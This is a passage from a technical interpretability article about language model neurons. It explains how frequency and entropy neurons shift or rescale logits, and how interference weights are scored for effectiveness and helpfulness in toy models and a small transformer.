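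They also measured how far each neuron moves the model's predictions toward or away from the token frequency distribution. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence D = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ), where pᵢ is the relative frequency of token *i* and qᵢ is the probability the model gives it. In the two Pythia models, some frequency neurons changed this divergence about as much as the entropy neurons described below. In GPT-2 Small, the entropy neurons changed it much more than the frequency neurons did.

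Higher activation of neuron 417 in layer 23 of Pythia 410M brings the model's predictions closer to the token frequency distribution, even though the neuron's weights promote rare tokens at the expense of common ones. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model predicts common tokens more often than their frequency warrants.

There is another explanation that doesn't require any general bias. If one adds t·v to the logits, the divergence changes at the rate

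dD/dt = Σ qᵢvᵢ − Σ pᵢvᵢ

Promoting rare tokens makes *t* negative, so it reduces the divergence wherever the model expects tokens that are more common than usual. In a model whose average prediction matches the true frequencies, this rate averages to zero over all positions. The neuron would still reduce the divergence if it were active mostly where common tokens are likely. Stolfo and colleagues' plotted example uses only positions where the model's top prediction was correct, and those predictions are probably mostly common tokens.

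This would also help explain a result on repeated text, where limiting neuron 417's activation to its earlier average raised the entropy of the predictions. Entropy is low when a model puts most of the probability on a few tokens, so the neuron had been making the model more confident on this text, although it made the model less confident in the plotted example. Promoting rare tokens lowers confidence if the expected token is common and raises it if the expected token is rare.

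A frequency neuron could easily be mistaken for one that promotes " though" and " however" together, because it changes the logits of equally frequent tokens by similar amounts. Checking unrelated tokens of the same frequency would distinguish the two, because a frequency neuron would change their logits too.

### Rescaling all the logits

A neuron can change every logit even if its direct logit weights are all zero. Suppose the final residual stream has length 100, and the neuron adds a vector of length 30 at a right angle to both the stream and every output direction. The stream's new length is

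√(100² + 30²) = 104.4

With RMSNorm, σ is proportional to this length, so every logit shrinks to 100/104.4 = 95.8% of its old value. With LayerNorm, the same holds for the part of the stream that remains after subtracting the mean. The order of the tokens stays the same, but their probabilities move closer together. A token that was 8 logits ahead of another goes from being 2,981 times as probable to about 2,130 times as probable.

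The table compares this neuron with a frequency neuron that adds 0.1*v*. The logits and frequencies are invented. Logits are relative to the vocabulary average, and the average log frequency corresponds to a token frequency of one in a million.

| Token | Frequency | Logit | Change from frequency neuron | Change from rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| " though" | 0.03% | 12 | +0.57 | −0.51 |
| " however" | 0.03% | 11 | +0.57 | −0.46 |
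| " the" | 4% | 8 | +1.06 | −0.34 |
| " neutrinos" | 0.00001% | −3 | −0.23 | +0.13 |

Both neurons move the logits of " though" and " however" together, and neither effect depends on the angle between the two output directions. The frequency neuron changes a given token's logit the same way in every context, apart from differences in the neuron's activation and σ. Rescaling changes a logit by an amount that depends on its current value, so the same token's logit falls where the token is likely and rises where it is unlikely.

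The effect also depends on what the stream already contains. If the stream has a component of 40 along the neuron's write vector, its new length is √(100² + 2·40·30 + 30²) = 115.3, and the logits shrink by 13%. If that component is −40, the neuron partly cancels it, so the length falls to 92.2 and the logits grow by about 8%. A neuron of this kind can therefore make a model either less or more confident.

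Splitting the neuron's direct logit weights into similarity and residual terms would miss its effect through the final normalization, because both terms are zero. Freezing the normalization scale σ removes this effect, which makes it easy to distinguish from a frequency neuron's direct effect.

### Entropy neurons and the effective null space

Entropy neurons are last-layer neurons that appear to work mainly by rescaling the logits. Gurnee and colleagues named them for their unusually strong effect on the entropy of GPT-2's predictions, but the mechanism was unclear. Stolfo and colleagues identified them by their write vectors, which are long and whose cosines with the output directions vary little across the vocabulary. Each neuron therefore adds nearly the same number to every logit. The vectors stay long despite weight decay, which suggests that these neurons are useful in some other way.

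The SVD of GPT-2 Small's unembedding matrix shows how this is possible. The singular values drop sharply to near zero around the 755th of 768, and the researchers call the remaining dozen or so directions an effective null space. Writing to this space changes the stream's length but has almost no direct effect on the logits. The six neurons whose effects depended strongly on σ write almost exclusively to it.

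Stolfo and colleagues extended the test to seven models: GPT-2 Small and Medium, Pythia 410M and 1B, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. For each last-layer neuron, they measured how much of its write vector lies in the effective null space, and how much freezing σ reduces its average effect on the loss. All seven models had a group of neurons that write mostly into this space. Freezing σ, which removes the effect of rescaling, reduced these neurons' effects by about 80% in GPT-2 Small, Phi-2 and LLaMA2 7B, but only by 30% to 40% in the Pythia models and Gemma 2B.

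The size of the null space may depend on how a model was trained. The researchers compared two versions of Pythia 160M, one trained with dropout, which randomly sets values to zero during training, and one trained without it. The dropout version's unembedding matrix had smaller singular values, and the difference was greatest for about the ten smallest. The researchers suggest that dropout encourages entropy neurons, but they didn't count the entropy neurons in the two versions.

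Neuron 2378 in GPT-2 Small's last layer shows how rescaling can be useful. Stolfo and colleagues repeated 100-token excerpts, which makes the second half of each sequence easy to predict. Capping the neuron's activation at its first-half average lowered the entropy in the second half by up to 70%. On natural text with repeated phrases, entropy fell by up to 20%. The neuron slightly increases the loss when the model is right, but it limits the loss when the model is confidently wrong. In one example, it is active at "Mes", after which the model wrongly predicts "otherapy".

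The signal comes partly from an attention head in layer 5 that helps the model continue repeated sequences. When the researchers forced this head to attend only to the first token, the neuron's average activation on the repeated half fell from about 9 to about 4. Two of the other entropy neurons seem to raise the model's confidence instead, since limiting their activation slightly raised the entropy. They might do this by cancelling a component already in the residual stream.

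### Later tests of entropy neurons

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* tests the rescaling mechanism directly in GPT-2 Medium by replacing σ with a constant throughout the model and fine-tuning the model to work that way. Holding any of the three strongest entropy neurons at its average activation increased the loss in the original model but had no effect in the version with constant σ. Fine-tuning alone may explain part of the change, because the neurons' effects were also weaker in a control model that kept its LayerNorm. But the effects disappeared only in the model with constant σ, which supports the rescaling mechanism.

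The model with constant σ was also overconfident. The average entropy of its predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53. Losing the entropy neurons could contribute, but the researchers think the drop is too large for that to be the only cause. Attention and the other MLP layers also have to handle a less regular residual stream once its length can vary freely.

Sun and colleagues found further evidence in Gemma 2 2B, using directions from a sparse autoencoder instead of neurons. Only 0.4% of the autoencoder directions in layer 25 were substantially aligned with the ten weakest directions of the unembedding, but these made up 40% of those active on more than a tenth of tokens. Removing some of them changed the entropy far more than removing random directions did, and freezing the RMSNorm scale greatly reduced the effect for the pair they tested. Others had almost no effect on entropy, so a direction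 that writes into the effective null space is not necessarily an entropy mechanism. Sun and colleagues suggest that these others may carry a signal for attention sinks, which are tokens that receive much of a head's attention when the head's output would not be useful.

Entropy neurons also don't seem to explain why chat models differ in confidence from their base models. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) selected ten candidates in each model's last layer by weight norm and logit variance, and found mostly the same neurons before and after post-training. That comparison uses only weights, so the same neurons could still be more or less active after post-training, which would rescale the logits differently.

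*Context Copying Modulation* (2025) studied whether models answer from the prompt or from what they learned in training when the two conflict. Fixing the entropy neurons' activations changed which source the models used more often than fixing those of 100 random sets of neurons. This result is harder to reconcile with pure rescaling, because dividing all logits by the same number can't change which token ranks first. If the models always chose the top token, the neurons must have changed their answers through the small direct effects that remain when σ is frozen.

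## Large logit weights that do not help prediction

Some of the logits that a neuron raises may not help prediction. The last layer of GPT-2 Large has 5,120 neurons, each with a direct logit weight on 50,257 tokens, or 257 million weights in total. The write vectors and output directions that determine these weights contain only about 71 million numbers, so training can't set every weight separately. It can set the ones that matter most for prediction, and the same vectors then determine the others.

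Some of a neuron's logit weights can be large even though they don't help prediction. An interference weight is a connection between interpretable parts of a model that is irrelevant or harmful to the model's predictions. Gradient descent does little to remove such a weight if the token is never plausible. A token that doesn't come next contributes −η(a/σ)pⱼuⱼ to the update for a last-layer write vector, and this contribution is tiny if pⱼ, the probability the model gives the token, is one in a million.

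### Interference in toy models

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, an informal note from Anthropic, trained a small network to copy 100 input features to its output through a layer with only 20 dimensions. Each feature was active 2% of the time. The network computes

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

where each column of *W* is the vector for one feature. The product WᵀW contains a weight from every feature to every other. Perfect copying would require a weight of 1 from each feature to itself and 0 everywhere else.

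Twenty dimensions are too few to represent 100 features without interference. If every feature keeps a weight of 1 on itself, the Welch bound implies that the other 9,900 weights have a root mean square of at least 0.2. These interference weights do limited harm because only two features are active on average, and a negative bias followed by the ReLU can remove small unwanted signals. When Olah and colleagues trained a second network from a different random seed, the useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other.

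A harder version of the task has a target with 128 inputs, 128 outputs and only about 205 of the 16,384 possible connections, which the network has to approximate through 16 dimensions. In the trained network, some interference weights are larger than some useful weights, so ignoring small weights would not cleanly separate the two.

In their note, Olah and colleagues consider two definitions of interference, which can give different results. The first defines interference as the difference between a weight and the ideal value it would have without the bottleneck. The second is based on how the loss changes when that weight alone is removed. Suppose a weight is 0.5 and its ideal value is 0.3. By the first definition, 0.2 of it is interference, but by the second, the whole weight is useful if removing it raises the loss. They call their results very preliminary.

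Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) provide some independent support in *Matryoshka attribution*. They reproduced the harder toy model, though they needed to freeze the weights leading into the narrow layer to get the same behaviour consistently. They then trained a method that ranks all the weights together by importance. Keeping only the top-ranked weights gave a lower loss than the full network, so the discarded weights were harmful as a group.

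The input features in these toy models are independent, but overlap can help when features tend to occur together. Suppose two words always occur together and share one dimension, each with a vector of length 1/√2. Each word then has a weight of 0.5 on itself and 0.5 on the other, so the contributions add up to 1 whenever the words are present. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, found this kind of overlap in networks trained to compress records of which of 10,000 common words appear in a Wikipedia passage. For example, "December" helped to reconstruct "Christmas". The pattern was more common with weight decay, because sharing dimensions this way allows shorter vectors.

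A weight that results from compression can therefore be useful, and its size alone isn't enough to tell whether it is. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) makes a similar point about sparse autoencoders and proposes a measure that combines the overlap between features with statistics on how those features are used.

### A language model as a table of weights

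Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for interference weights in a one-layer transformer trained on English text and code, with a 256-dimensional residual stream and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. Because MLP neurons tend to be polysemantic, the researchers replaced them with 4,096 features from a transcoder, a network that learns to imitate an MLP layer using rarely active units. They then multiplied out the matrices to get direct connections between tokens, positions, features and logits, including connections that pass through attention. This turned 2.9 million parameters into 331 million weights.

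One group of these weights connects the current token to the logits, bypassing attention and the MLP. Each weight is the dot product of the current token's input embedding with another token's output direction. A neuron's direct logit weight is calculated the same way, but with the neuron's write vector instead of an input embedding. Since the transformer has no normalization layers, each weight is exactly what this path adds to the logit.

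### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues score each weight in two ways. Effectiveness measures how much the weight changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse. Let δ be the list of amounts that the weight adds to the logits at one position. Then

effectiveness = ½ E[Varₚ(δ)]

The variance is over the entries of δ, each weighted by the probability *p* that the model gives its token, and E is the average over positions. The result approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions with and without the weight. Adding the same number to every logit gives a variance of zero, because it doesn't change the prediction.

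If the weight affects only the logit of token *j*, the formula becomes ½ E[δⱼ²pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)]. A weight that adds 1 to the logit of a token with 20% probability scores 0.08. If the token's probability is one in a million, the same weight scores 0.0000005.

Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when one removes the weight. For a single logit, it is

helpfulness = E[log(1 − pⱼ(1 − exp(−δⱼ))) + δⱼyⱼ]

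where yⱼ is again 1 if token *j* comes next and 0 otherwise. If δⱼ is positive, the logarithm is negative, because removing the weight frees probability for the other tokens. Only the second term can compensate for this, and it is zero unless token *j* comes next. A weight that raises a token that never comes next must therefore be harmful.

For small δⱼ, expanding the logarithm connects the two measures:

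helpfulness ≈ E[δⱼ(yⱼ − pⱼ)] + effectiveness

The expectation on the right is the weight multiplied by the negative of the loss gradient. If training could adjust this weight alone, it would stop where the gradient was zero, and the weight's helpfulness would equal its effectiveness. Every weight that affected the predictions would then be helpful. A harmful weight can remain because reducing it would also change other weights that share the same parameters, or because training stopped too early. The transformer's loss was still falling when its training ended, so the second explanation may apply here.

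### From "IN" to "utions"

The transformer can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN". But the largest direct weight from "IN" is on "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. This weight can therefore only hurt prediction, but it has very little effect because its effectiveness is about 1,000 times lower than that of the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting the weights by effectiveness instead of size puts "T" first and "E" second, followed by other upper-case continuations.

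The weights from "IN" roughly follow a normal distribution, as those of a random vector would. One of the 4,096 weights has to be the largest, so being the largest is weak evidence that a weight has a function. Turner and colleagues infer that this weight is large because the residual stream is narrow, since there would be no reason for it to be large if the weights were trained directly. This is plausible, but it doesn't identify which useful weights produce this one as a side effect.

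The weight might be large because the output direction of "utions" resembles those of some tokens that do follow "IN". An embedding that promotes those tokens would then also promote "utions". The weight would still be an interference weight, because that label depends on whether the weight is useful, regardless of its origin.

Large weights sometimes do help prediction. One transcoder feature responds to Chinese text. Its largest positive weights are on the Chinese full stop and on bytes that begin Chinese characters, and its most negative weights are on tokens such as " European" and " fran". The large positive weights are among the helpful ones, and sorting by effectiveness barely changes the list. Another feature responds to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, but its largest weights are on tokens in Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness moves those tokens down,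 though some harmful weights remain among the helpful ones near the top.

### How much interference there is

To measure the combined effect of the ineffective weights, the researchers removed them starting with the least effective. Removing 70% of all weights raised the loss on new text by about 0.01 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms), from 3.38. Removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Removing the smallest weights first instead raised the loss more at every level of removal.

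Ineffective weights are therefore common, but removing them still leaves 15% of the weights. That is 50 million, about 17 times the number of parameters in the original transformer. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, nearly half had positive average helpfulness, though many of these were too small to matter much. The researchers estimate that 2.4% of the weights account for 90% of the total positive helpfulness, and that 13.6% account for 99%.

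Harmful weights worsen prediction much less than helpful ones improve it. In the sample, the positive scores added up to about 13 times the negative ones in magnitude. In each group of weights, the most helpful weight had at least ten times the effect of any harmful one. These sums add up the effects of removing one weight at a time, and removing several together can have a different effect.

### What carries over to neurons in large models

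The geometric part of the argument applies to any neuron. GPT-2 Large has 39 tokens per dimension of its residual stream, compared with 16 in the tiny transformer, so a neuron's logit weights can vary even less independently. But its wider stream makes chance alignments smaller. The largest cosine between a random write vector and any output direction would be about 0.23 in the tiny transformer and 0.12 in GPT-2 Large. If a GPT-2 Large neuron's write vector had a cosine of 0.3 with the output direction for " however", chance alignment would be a poor explanation, but the weight could still be a side effect of promoting a similar token.

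The results about transcoder features apply less directly to neurons. A feature's weights may be easier to interpret than a neuron's because a neuron can mix several features, each with its own useful and useless connections. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that many transcoder features are essentially neurons, which would reduce this difference. But it also describes features for the word "red" that combine several polysemantic neurons. The example of "IN" and "utions" avoids this problem because it involves only tokens and logits.

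A neuron in a model such as GPT-2 can also change the normalization scale σ. Scores calculated with σ frozen cover only the neuron's direct effects.

The computation required is a serious obstacle to scoring a whole large model, but not to scoring one neuron's direct effects. Both formulas for single logits need only the neuron's activation, σ, the model's probabilities and the actual next token, which can all be recorded while running the model on text. For one neuron in GPT-2 Large, this means keeping running totals for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. Estimating the sign of a weight's helpfulness still takes a lot of text, because a single weight usually helps at some positions and hurts at others. Weights between internal features take much more computation to score, and Turner and colleagues say that their measures don't scale well to these weights in the largest models.

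The evidence of interference weights in such models is only indirect. Anthropic researchers had earlier found many large-scale connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku that went unused, because the two features they joined were never active together across millions of tokens. The researchers suspected interference but had not measured its effect on the loss.

### Scoring a neuron's residual term

The two measures can help judge a neuron's residual term on a token that is nearly orthogonal to the reference token. Write rⱼ for this residual term, measured after subtracting the neuron's average weight over the vocabulary. It adds δⱼ = a rⱼ/σ to the logit, and its effectiveness is

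½ rⱼ² E[(a/σ)²pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)]

The same δⱼ in the helpfulness formula gives the change in loss from removing only the residual term. One has to subtract that term directly from the logit, because any edit to the write vector would also change other tokens' logits.

In this invented example, a last-layer neuron promotes " though" and has a residual term of 2 on each of three other tokens. Whenever the neuron is active, a/σ is 0.5, so the residual term adds 1 to each of those three tokens' logits. The scores below are averages over the positions where the neuron is active.

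| Token | Model's probability | How often it comes next | Effectiveness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| " however" | 10% | 10% | 0.045 | +0.035 |
| " thought" | 2% | Never | 0.010 | −0.013 |
| "utions" | 0.0001% | Never | 0.0000005 | −0.0000006 |

All three residual terms are equally large, but only the one on " however" improves predictions. That improvement would support the idea that training led the neuron to promote both tokens because they fit the same contexts, but it wouldn't prove it, since a side effect of compression can also be useful. The weight on " thought" measurably worsens predictions and the weight on "utions" barely affects them, so neither needs to be explained by the neuron's function.

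Scores for single tokens don't add up to a score for a group. Suppose " though" and " however" each have a probability of 40%, and a neuron adds 1 to both logits. Each weight alone has an effectiveness of 0.12, but their combined effectiveness is only 0.08, because raising both logits equally leaves the two tokens' relative probabilities unchanged. To score a shared boost, one should therefore also include all the group's contributions in δ at once.

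The " an" neuron of GPT-2 Large is a good candidate for this test. If it is active mostly in the middle of sentences, its weight on " An" should have almost no effectiveness. The similarity between " An" and " an" might explain why the weight is large, and the low effectiveness would explain why training did not remove it. We would then not need to look for a way that promoting " An" helps the model.
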